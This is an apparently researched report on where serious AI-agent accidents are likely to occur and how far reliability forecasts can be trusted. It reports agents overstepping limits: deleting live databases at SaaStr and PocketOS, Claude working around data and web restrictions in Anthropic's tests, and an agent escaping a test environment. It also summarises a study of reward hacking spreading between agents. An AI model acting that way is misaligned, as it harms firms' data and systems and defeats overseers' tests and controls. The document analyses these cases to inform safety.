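The scope of an approval can matter as much as who gives it. In one test, a tool changed after the user had approved it. When the approval applied to the tool's name, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions. When the system checked each time that the tool's description had not changed, harm never occurred.

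On the tests that each model failed most often, restating the rule in the user's message reduced harm only slightly, from 85–98% of sessions to 67–80%. A warning attached to the tool's output worked better when it named the danger and its consequence. It reduced harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though other models still did harm in up to 62% of sessions. In a separate test, researchers told agents not to message one another, and 39 of the 50 agents that lacked something they needed posted requests for it anyway.

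Agents may follow a warning more often than a rule because they don't connect the rule with what they are about to do. In 164 harmful sessions from two of the models, the agent never named the danger before acting, although in 64 of them it had already read evidence of it. But someone has to know about a hazard to warn of it, and an organisation that knows its tests can erase live data could instead run them where they can't reach that data.

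### Replit, July 2025

The founder of SaaStr, a business for software entrepreneurs, was developing an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the live database even though he had declared a freeze on changes and had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission.

The freeze was only an instruction. Nothing technical separated the agent's development work from the live site, and the two shared a database. When Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt the incident, they asked agents to fix a broken search feature. Running the ordinary tests erased 1,206 live records, and the agents ran them in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, no records disappeared in any of 15 sessions.

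The researchers had to invent some of the details, so the test shows that a shared database can cause such a loss, but not exactly how SaaStr's happened. Newer products may handle the situation better. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both asked for permission in this test, and neither erased the records.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where changes are tried out before they go live. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports 30 hours of disruption.

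The agent had safety rules, and Jer Crane, the firm's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) that it later listed the ones it had broken. The list shows that the agent could state the rules, but it isn't reliable evidence of why it broke them.

Two technical limits were missing. The agent had found an access token, a kind of digital key, on the user's machine. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the token had been issued for managing web domains but also allowed its holder to delete live data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the whole account. Railway offered narrower tokens but had not made that option obvious.

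The other missing limit was a delay. Someone who deleted the data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's systems, which deleted it immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent this way. It also recovered the database, so the permanent loss was much smaller than it first appeared.

### Anthropic's tests, October 2026

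Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several incidents on real websites, some run by US government agencies, that occurred while Claude was doing test exercises and internal work with access to the live web. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, and in others it worked around restrictions on data or on its own web tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one incident Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide.

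In this case, the tests relied on Claude to recognise when to stop, with no technical barrier between them and the outside world. A test could use imitation websites or block the agent from submitting anything to real ones. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. They still matter for forecasting because some of the restrictions that Claude worked around were technical. These technical restrictions blocked the usual route to the data but not every route, as did the restrictions that failed in Wang, Alam and colleagues' adapted tests.

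### The failures that nobody counts

All three collections depend on public reports, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. ROGUE-AI's 77 incidents in ten months are equivalent to about 92 a year, roughly seven times the 13 in 2025. Reported incidents per task rose only if the amount of delegated work grew less than about sevenfold in 2026. Greater press interest could also have increased the number of reports even if the number of failures stayed the same.

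The records miss many failures too. A firm that quietly restores a deleted database from a backup has little reason to publicise the failure, while Crane's post about PocketOS attracted more than 6.8 million views. Searches of existing databases also miss incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search passed over and found 23 that belonged in their set. If the others are similar, the search missed about 230 incidents.

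A few prolific sources can also skew the results. In the registry's main group of records, 24% involved real harm, but this rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded, partly because some of those sources mostly publish demonstrations.

The most serious gap in the evidence on limits is that successful ones are almost never reported. If PocketOS had used a narrower token, the agent's command would have failed and nobody outside the company would have heard about it. The incident records therefore contain many agents with too much access and very few whose limits held, so they can show how limits fail but not how often.

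### Does the task or the access explain the damage?

An agent's access explains the size of the damage better than the type of task does. The agents at SaaStr and PocketOS were doing ordinary software development, the kind of work organisations delegate most, but each could destroy a company's live data. Anyone judging by the task alone would have expected a bug or a wasted afternoon, but they could have predicted the worst case by listing everything the agent's login allowed.

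The simulations support this conclusion, though less strongly than the gap between 18–33% and 1% suggests. The researchers designed the matched versions to make the reported harm impossible without the hazard, so the 1% figure was largely guaranteed. The simulations are more useful for showing that the researchers could remove the danger without changing the task. Differences between the tests also explained 75% of the variation in harm, compared with 2% for differences between the models. But the tests differed in their tasks as well as their surroundings, so the 75% can't all be due to access. Some hazards, such as an amount in the wrong unit, had little to do with access.

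The type of task still affects how often an agent makes a mistake, and it determines how much access the agent needs. The payments office can stop an invoice-matching agent from changing bank details without affecting its ability to match invoices. If the office gives that agent a login for the whole accounts system, a task whose typical error costs £2,000 could lead to a £100,000 loss. An agent whose job is to change bank details needs permission to do so, so the office has to rely on the phone call, the cap on payments to new accounts and the overnight hold.

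## Which sectors are likely to have serious accidents first?

The harm an agent can do depends on the system around it as well as on its access. An agent that deletes one shop's stock records disrupts that shop for a week, but the same mistake in a payment network could stop thousands of firms from paying their staff. Charles Perrow, who classified work by its exceptions in 1967, published a theory in 1984 about which systems turn small failures into disasters.

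### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow attributed some serious accidents to a combination of two properties. Interactive complexity means that failures tend to combine in ways operators do not foresee. Tight coupling means that the system lacks slack, so a failure in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because he thought a system with both properties would eventually have one, however well people ran it, not because he thought they would be common.

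His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of the reactor core melted in 1979. The trouble began during a routine job, while workers were clearing a blocked water filter. The main pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. Reserve pumps started but delivered no water, because someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the operators had trained for the anomalies they expected and not for this combination.

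Clearing a filter would not have looked dangerous on its own. The danger came from the other faults in the plant and from how quickly one led to the next, so a forecaster who scored each task separately, as Gao and Huang do, would have missed it.

Perrow placed industries on a chart according to the two properties. These are some of his examples:

| | Simple, predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
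|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

Charles Perrow expected normal accidents in industries that are both complex and tightly coupled. Other industries can still have disasters. For example, a dam can burst because a single part fails, without any surprising interaction between parts.

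Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem, because the two properties call for opposite remedies. People on the spot need freedom to investigate when failures combine unexpectedly, but everyone needs to follow a rehearsed response immediately when failures spread fast. He placed industries on the chart by judgement rather than measurement, so the chart is more useful for asking questions about a system than for calculating its risk.

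Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, agree that accidents can happen when every part works as intended. But they argue that before most famous disasters, people knew of the hazards and failed to act for social, political or economic reasons. If they are right, accidents are easier to forecast than Perrow's theory implies, because forecasters can look for known hazards that nobody has fixed.

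### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. All three were complex and tightly coupled, yet had very few serious accidents. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not.

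Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) write in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that high-reliability organisations avoid Perrow's dilemma by sharing goals and a safety culture throughout while leaving decisions to the people at the scene. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on deck can stop a landing. These organisations also train constantly and treat small errors as possible signs of a larger fault.

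The political scientist Scott Sagan, who compared the two theories in a 1993 book on nuclear weapons, was less optimistic. He warned that extra safeguards can backfire by making a system more complicated, letting people assume someone else is checking, and tempting managers to run everything faster. An office that adds an AI checker could have all three problems.

According to Williams and Yampolskiy, Shrivastava and colleagues later tried to reconcile high-reliability research with Perrow's theory through the idea of practical drift, in which everyday work slowly departs from the written procedures. People find shortcuts, and for years nothing goes wrong because the parts of the organisation rarely have to work closely together. Then an emergency requires everyone to coordinate using procedures that nobody follows any more. On this account, high-reliability research describes the early years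 of a process that ends as Perrow's theory describes. Shrivastava and colleagues add that an inevitable accident does not matter in practice if it is likely to come long after the system has closed. This removes the contradiction, but forecasters still cannot use it to estimate how long the drift will take.

It is also unclear how well the lessons from aircraft carriers apply to AI agents. Crews learned over decades how their equipment fails. A firm that replaces its agent's model every few months has much less time to learn, and it may no longer employ the people who would have noticed a problem.

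### How agents could change a system

Agents can tighten coupling by removing delays. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) applies Perrow's theory to AI inside organisations, where an output can pass quickly through automated steps into a decision that is hard to reverse. Suppose a supplier's agent sends new bank details, the manufacturer's agent updates the record and the bank's agent releases the next payment. Three clerks might take three days to do this, and each would have a chance to ask questions. Agents that are all working exactly as intended could finish it in a minute.

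Much office work is loosely coupled only because people are slow. Agents may therefore tighten the coupling more in an accounts department than in a nuclear plant, where machines already respond within seconds.

Organisations that use the same model can fail at the same time. Suppose 100 firms each use an agent with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, one firm will fail each year, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more firms fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. But if all the firms use the same model and the failures come from a flaw in it, all 100 will fail together in about one year in 100, and none will fail in the other years.

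EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned about traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data. He also said that agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond. In a bank run, each agent might be doing what its depositor wants, and the harm would come from all of them doing it at once.

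Agents can also create unplanned links between firms. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A risk assessment of only Hugging Face's own agents would not have covered the OpenAI agent.

Some evidence suggests that agent failures involve several parts of a system. *The CASE Framework* (2026) assigned 51 of 62 documented failures (82%) to more than one layer of the system (one layer, for example, coordinates several agents). This only weakly supports Perrow, because a failure can involve two layers in a predictable way.

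Some uses of agents should make systems safer. An agent that reads every log could connect two small faults that different engineers ignored, and one that can rebuild a server in minutes gives the system more room to recover from a failure. However, Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a system that misdiagnoses a fault can be worse than one that only reports a malfunction. At Three Mile Island, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion.

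### Cheating that spreads between agents

A firm can list in advance which models it uses and which systems they can reach, but it is harder to anticipate how agents will influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied such influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade them to write code designed only to pass the test.

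These are the main results for what agents saw before they submitted their own work. The rows come from different experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 cheat in 172, but rejecting cheats did not prevent more cheating while other agents could read how to do it. A third of the agents that saw the rejected cheats still cheated.

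Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In teams whose shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents when it was missing.

An automatic quality check helped to spread the failure, which fits Perrow's account of accidents. Tests of single agents would have missed it, because the same models rarely cheated when working alone.

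Vaid then connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Nothing was labelled "accepted". When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%.

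The results also suggest that starting each task with a fresh agent may be an easy safeguard. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, however, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference nearly disappeared (39% and 32%) when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

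The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on how the models are tested.

All the tasks were programming problems that agents could not pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The nearest equivalent in an office might be a form that requires a tax number from suppliers who don't have one. If an agent invented a number and the system accepted it, other agents that read the record might do the same, which would turn one small error into hundreds of similar ones. Nobody knows how often this happens in practice.

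### Getting used to small violations

People can also drift into breaking rules together. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was dangerous.

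Barkett and colleagues argue that companies developing AI are drifting in the same way. They identify four causes:

- Production pressure. Competition makes safety work look like a delay.
- False assurance. People treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy. Concerns get stuck in one department and never reach those who could act on them.
- Weaker independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX, the airliner that crashed twice in 2018 and 2019, on behalf of the regulator.

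The comparison is plausible, but Barkett and colleagues chose three organisations that had disasters. They acknowledge that such cases show how drift works, not how often it leads to disaster. Many companies under the same pressures presumably never have one.

Their paper concerns AI developers, but false assurance could easily arise in a firm that uses agents. In the earlier payments office figures, unchecked changes of bank details cause a £100,000 loss about once in five years. If the clerks stop phoning suppliers, there is a 55% chance that three years will pass without a loss. By then the office may conclude that the calls were unnecessary.

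Similar drift happens in regulated industries too. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found it in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. Barkett and colleagues want AI to have independent investigators who publish what went wrong, as some of these industries do.

### What the incident counts can show

Public records can't be used to calculate how many accidents agents cause per thousand tasks in each sector, which a forecaster would like to know, because they leave out the tasks that went well. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their own registry has this limitation.

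Broader collections mix agents with other kinds of AI. For May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) listed 18 incidents under physical-world autonomy and robotics, some involving robotaxis, delivery robots and public-warning systems. It listed 8 under public-sector power, civil rights and automated institutional decisions, some involving facial recognition and access to social benefits. These counts don't show how dangerous robots are relative to public administration, because the categories cover such different things.

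The OECD's AI incident monitor had about 17,600 entries by September 2026, covering hazards as well as harm. One entry, *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), records a speech about what trading agents might do. A count by sector would add that speech to finance's total, so a sector could appear the most dangerous because its regulators voice the most concern in public.

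The collections also overlap little. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two large databases and found 20 in one and 16 in the other, but only six in both.

Tests avoid some of these problems. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), agents produced defects in 41.6% of turns in finance and 41.9% in health care. If agents really make mistakes equally often in the two sectors, any difference in accidents must come from what happens after a mistake. But the three main types of defect also occurred almost equally often, so the similarity may reflect the design of the test.

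### Six sectors compared

Without reliable counts, a forecast must rest mostly on how each sector works. A serious accident here is one that kills someone, costs at least £10 million or stops an essential service for many people. Driver-assistance systems have already been involved in fatal crashes, so the comparison covers agents in offices, data centres and control rooms. The table gives a judgement about each sector and uses "probably" where the evidence is weakest.

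| Sector | Use of agents | Checking the work | Undoing a mistake | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and cloud operations | Highest | Often quick, using tests | Easy with backups, sometimes impossible without | Tight in shared services |
| Payments and finance | Growing, mostly for low-risk work | Easy for sums, hard for fraud | Often impossible once money has left | Tight |
| Health care | Probably mostly paperwork | Often needs a clinician | Impossible for some injuries | Tight in emergencies |
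| Public administration | Probably limited | Slow, as errors may surface only on appeal | Money is repayable, hardship is not | Loose |
| Energy and water | Probably rare in control rooms | Fast for equipment with sensors | Power can return, damaged equipment may not | Very tight |
| Customer service | Common | Easy for one reply, costly for all | Usually cheap | Loose |

Software developers use agents heavily and can reverse most mistakes easily, so the sector should have many small losses and a few large ones. Most failed changes take a developer an afternoon to fix. The exceptions are failures in live systems that other firms depend on. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that when Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service in China offline, the people who lost access had never dealt with the agent. The official cybersecurity guidance of May 2026 recommended agents mainly for low-risk tasks,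 and would rule out much of the work on such systems if firms followed it.

In finance, a mistake can become expensive within minutes. In 2012, a faulty software release at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent out millions of unwanted orders and cost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that released trading software could make the same mistake.

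Financial firms have been fairly cautious so far. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She said consumers and merchants mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still made the payments. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) also lists fraud detection and customer service as existing uses.

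This may not last, since technology companies and payment firms are working to automate the final step. Speakers at an industry conference said that banks had not designed their fraud and identity checks for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). A bank may suspect a thief when it sees an unusual payment at three in the morning, but an honest customer's agent could easily pay at that hour.

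Regulators disagree somewhat about how much people can supervise. In October, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, advised firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Reuters reports that the board had strengthened its June draft and dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees". But Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a person to supervise every action. The Bank of England is considering kill switches that could stop trading across a whole market. In January, the chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee doubted that the financial sector was ready for a major AI incident, according to Computer Weekly.

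Health care differs because a single error can kill. Kroll and colleagues describe the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s while operators and regulators discounted the reports. They also describe software that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. It underestimated the needs of Black patients in the US because they had received less care for equivalent conditions, and these errors did not look like an accident. An agent that delays referrals for the wrong patients could likewise do serious harm before anyone connects the cases.

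An accident in public administration can be serious even if it is slow and simple. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a simple averaging rule to claim unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. Perrow's chart would not have identified the scheme as a particular risk, because welfare agencies are loosely coupled. The scheme caused harm by repeating one bad decision on people who found it hard to challenge. AI agents could repeat such a decision faster, but an agency would have a chance to stop them if it published its rules and answered appeals promptly.

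Failures can spread most dangerously in energy and water systems. In August 2003, some of an Ohio power company's lines failed after touching overgrown trees, and a fault in alarm software left operators unaware of the problem. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the US and Canada. But protective devices can disconnect equipment regardless of an agent's instructions, and an operator can let an agent read sensors without letting it open valves. The greater near-term risk may come through office systems and software updates.

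Customer service will probably have the most frequent small losses after software. A wrong refund costs little, and a customer who gets too small a refund will usually complain. An agent with access to every customer's records could do much more harm, because one mistake could disclose millions of them.

### Will regulation keep accidents out of critical services?

One view is that early accidents will cluster in lightly regulated digital work. Software firms adopted agents first and can give them access to live systems without outside approval. Banks, hospitals and power companies face inspections and liability, so they move more slowly and start with safer tasks. The evidence so far supports this view. The losses at SaaStr and PocketOS occurred in software, and Breeden's account of trading firms suggests that finance has avoided giving agents its riskier work.

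The opposing view is that caution will not protect critical services, because they buy technology from less cautious firms. A hospital that bans agents may still keep its records with a cloud company that uses them. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals at the same time. That failure shows how widely a supplier's mistake can spread, although an agent did not cause it. EconoTimes reports that in November Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, named the concentration of technology providers as a risk.

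Both views could be right about the same accident, which might start at a software company and do its worst harm in a hospital. They differ over how much of the harm would reach critical services, which depends on whether those services can manage without their suppliers for a while. Breeden suggests that important financial firms might need entirely separate backup systems, or a way for one bank to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's banks planned for in 2022.

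The first view is more useful for predicting where accidents will begin, and the second for predicting who will be harmed. The second has less evidence behind it because the clearest case of an accident caused by an agent, the Kiro outage, affected one service in one country. But a single failure at a major supplier would prove it right, and rules that apply only to banks and hospitals would do little to prevent such a failure.

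### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in November shows how easily people could blame agents for an accident the agents did not cause. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press that Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages the next day.

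The US government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, although the outages together look like the kind of spreading failure that Perrow described. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI and agents were not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

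AI did play an indirect part in at least one case. It had helped find security flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and organisations hurried to install the patches. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some of the National Security Agency's systems failed to restart afterwards. Breeden had warned in June that patching could itself disrupt services.

So far, the evidence doesn't show that an agent took the harmful action in any of these outages. A forecaster who counted them all as AI accidents would have seen a sudden wave across technology, aviation, banking and government. Large outages happened before agents existed, so a few will occur by chance in any month when firms are adopting agents. To blame an agent for an outage, investigators need to identify the action that started the failure and show that the agent took it.

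### The likely order

The evidence supports this ranking of where the first widely recognised serious accident caused by an agent will start:

| Rank | Sector | Small losses | Most likely kind of serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software and cloud operations | Very frequent | A shared service fails or loses many customers' data |
| 2 | Payments and finance | Frequent | Wrong payments or trades multiply before anyone stops them |
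| 3 | Health care | Probably occasional | A patient misses or receives the wrong treatment |
| 4 | Customer service | Very frequent | An agent discloses a large store of personal records |
| 5 | Public administration | Probably occasional | An agency repeats an unlawful decision thousands of times |
| 6 | Energy and water | Probably rare | A local fault spreads through a network |

Many documented cases make it almost certain that software leads in small losses, but it is less certain that the first serious accident will start there. A reasonable estimate is a 60% chance for software, 20% for finance and 20% for the other four sectors combined. These figures are judgements, and the order of the last four is little better than a guess, because it depends on how much access organisations in those sectors have already given to agents.

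Health care might have the first serious accident without anyone recognising it. If an agent loses a referral and the patient dies months later, doctors may reasonably blame the disease, whereas thousands of customers notice a cloud outage within minutes.

The ranking also depends on the definition of a serious accident. If only deaths counted, health care would probably move to first place and customer service to last. If only losses above £1 billion counted, energy would rise, and finance would be much closer to software because it combines tight coupling with very large sums. A low position in the table means a sector is less likely to have an early accident, not that an accident there would do less harm.

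## How far can such forecasts be trusted?

Forecasts about agents are too new to have much of a track record, but forecasts about automation have a long one. Two of the best known were wrong in opposite directions. One underestimated what machines could do, while the other gave occupations risk scores that did little to predict which jobs would disappear.

### Truck drivers and underwriters

In 2003, Autor and colleagues placed truck driving among the tasks where computers had "limited opportunities for substitution or complementarity". They reasoned that nobody could write down explicit rules for driving, or for reading a scrawled cheque. Software now reads handwriting, and Waymo's driverless cars carry passengers through cities within set limits.

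The 2003 claim was about what computers could do "at present", and a footnote mentioned that pattern-recognition software, such as neural networks, was under development. That kind of software overturned the forecast because it learns from examples, so a machine may be able to drive even though people still can't write down all the rules of driving.

In *The Future of Employment*, which first appeared in 2013, Frey and Osborne (2016) estimated how easily computers could take over 702 US occupations. They considered three obstacles to automation, which were the need for perception and dexterity, creativity, and social skill. They concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk, over a period that *Behind the headline number* gives as the next 10 to 20 years. This is an estimate of the share of jobs that technology could make it possible to automate, not the share that would be lost.

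Changes in employment hardly followed the risk scores. *Oops* (2022), from the US technology think tank ITIF, notes that the economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. The number of insurance underwriters, who had the highest risk score, grew by 16.4% by the end of 2021. Recreational therapists had the lowest score, and their number fell by 8.9%. Across all occupations, the correlation between risk and job loss was 0.26, so the scores accounted for only about 7% of the variation. The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines* (2019) concluded that the scores added nothing to economists' understanding of how employment had changed.

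These checks came early, since ITIF's figures stop before even the ten-year period was over. But they do expose a weak step in the reasoning, from a machine being able to do a job to a firm using it. As The Conversation points out, the firm also needs money to invest, trained staff and sometimes legal permission.

The scores were unreliable too. Experts labelled 70 occupations by hand, and a statistical model extended their labels to the rest. According to American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, the model's results contradicted some of the labels it was trained on. The experts thought computers could not replace restaurant servers, but the model gave that job a 94% chance of disappearing.

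Neither forecast included an estimate of how often machines would do harm, so we can't tell from this record whether anyone can predict safety. The record does suggest that claims about what agents can't do will go out of date first. For example, a claim that agents can't work out foreign tax might be wrong within a year. But a better model wouldn't change whether a bank can recover a stolen payment, because that depends on banking rules and how fast the thief moves.

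### What a clean record proves

Suppose the payments office tries an agent on 300 invoices and finds no harmful errors. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

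By the statistical rule of three, an agent's failure rate could still be 1% after 300 runs without an error, which would mean 100 harmful errors in 10,000 actions. An agent with the 0.5% error rate assumed for the payments office would complete 300 runs without an error 22% of the time.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many clean tests a regulator would need if they thought a system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and considered releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The last column of the table gives the results.

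| Failure rate to rule out | Errors in 10,000 actions at that rate | Clean runs, rule of three | Clean runs for the cautious regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 300 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3,000 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 30,000 | 92,097 |

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 runs of one model. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs has a 92% chance of finding none. The paper's alternative to counting failures directly is to make them more common, measure their rate in batches of about 1,000 runs or fewer, and extrapolate back to the normal rate. This saves a lot of testing, but the estimate becomes less certain the further the extrapolation goes.

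### When 300 runs are not 300 trials

The rule of three applies only if each run is drawn independently from the cases the agent will handle. Running the agent ten times on each of 30 invoices gives 300 runs but only 30 different cases. If the agent always treats the same invoice in the same way, a trial with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 10%.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With *M* tasks and *N* attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

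$$\text{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{q}{N}\right)$$

Here *τ*² measures how much the success rate differs between tasks, and *q* measures the randomness of a single attempt. More attempts per task reduce only the second term. In their simulated example of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points, so the 400 attempts are worth only about 47 independent ones. Treating them as 400 separate tasks would give a standard error of 2.5 points.

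Running more attempts also can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks. The office can learn little from a trial in March about how the agent will handle invoices that arrive only at the end of the tax year.

Runs can also affect one another. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step an agent takes depends on what came before it. An agent that misreads a supplier's discount and saves the mistake in its notes may get the next 50 invoices from that supplier wrong. The errors therefore come in clusters, which a short trial can easily miss.

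After a model update, the count of clean runs has to start again because the earlier runs tested the old version. The new version may be better on average and still fail at tasks the old one could do. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training, using the business workflows from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark that checks the final records and any side effects. In banking support, the average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but it fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Chance may explain many of those falls, since only 46 of the 97 changes in either direction were statistically clear. Even so, the office can't assume that an update preserves every earlier success.

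At 10,000 invoices a year, the office would need three years to collect 30,000 clean runs, and its supplier will probably replace the model several times before then. The old runs still provide some evidence about a new version if it is similar, but nobody can say how much without testing the new version.

The office can recover much of the lost evidence by keeping old invoices with their correct results and testing every new version of the agent on them before it goes live. This works less well for bank details, because past fraudulent emails don't show how an agent would handle new ones.

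### Do agents repeat their successes?

AI agents often get different results when they repeat the same task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 50 professional tasks five times each and graded every attempt as a pass, a partial success or a failure. The grade changed between attempts on 18% of the tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, the steadiest model, and on 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

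In public records of agents attempting computing tasks on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench, the result changed over five attempts in 68 of the 180 cases where the recorded attempt was a pass. This happened in 21 of the 43 passes by Claude Fable 5.1, a strong recent model.

Newer versions were not always more consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on the professional tasks. Five attempts are too few to measure this variation precisely. In a separate series of runs on 87 tasks, which included the same 50, Sonnet's grade changed on only 25% of them.

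Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency with a score for each task:

$$C_t = (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

Here *p̂*<sub>t</sub> is the share of attempts at task *t* that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Average scores were low for all fifteen models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Many models also gave different results when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, although most were little affected by simulated technical faults.

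Counting constant failure as consistent makes sense for delegation. Suppose two agents each match 90% of invoices correctly. The first has a 90% chance of success on every invoice, so it would get a given invoice right five times in a row only 59% of the time. The second always succeeds on 90% of invoices and always fails on the rest. The office could safely delegate most of its invoices to the second agent once it knew which ones to hold back. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never, which would help with this.

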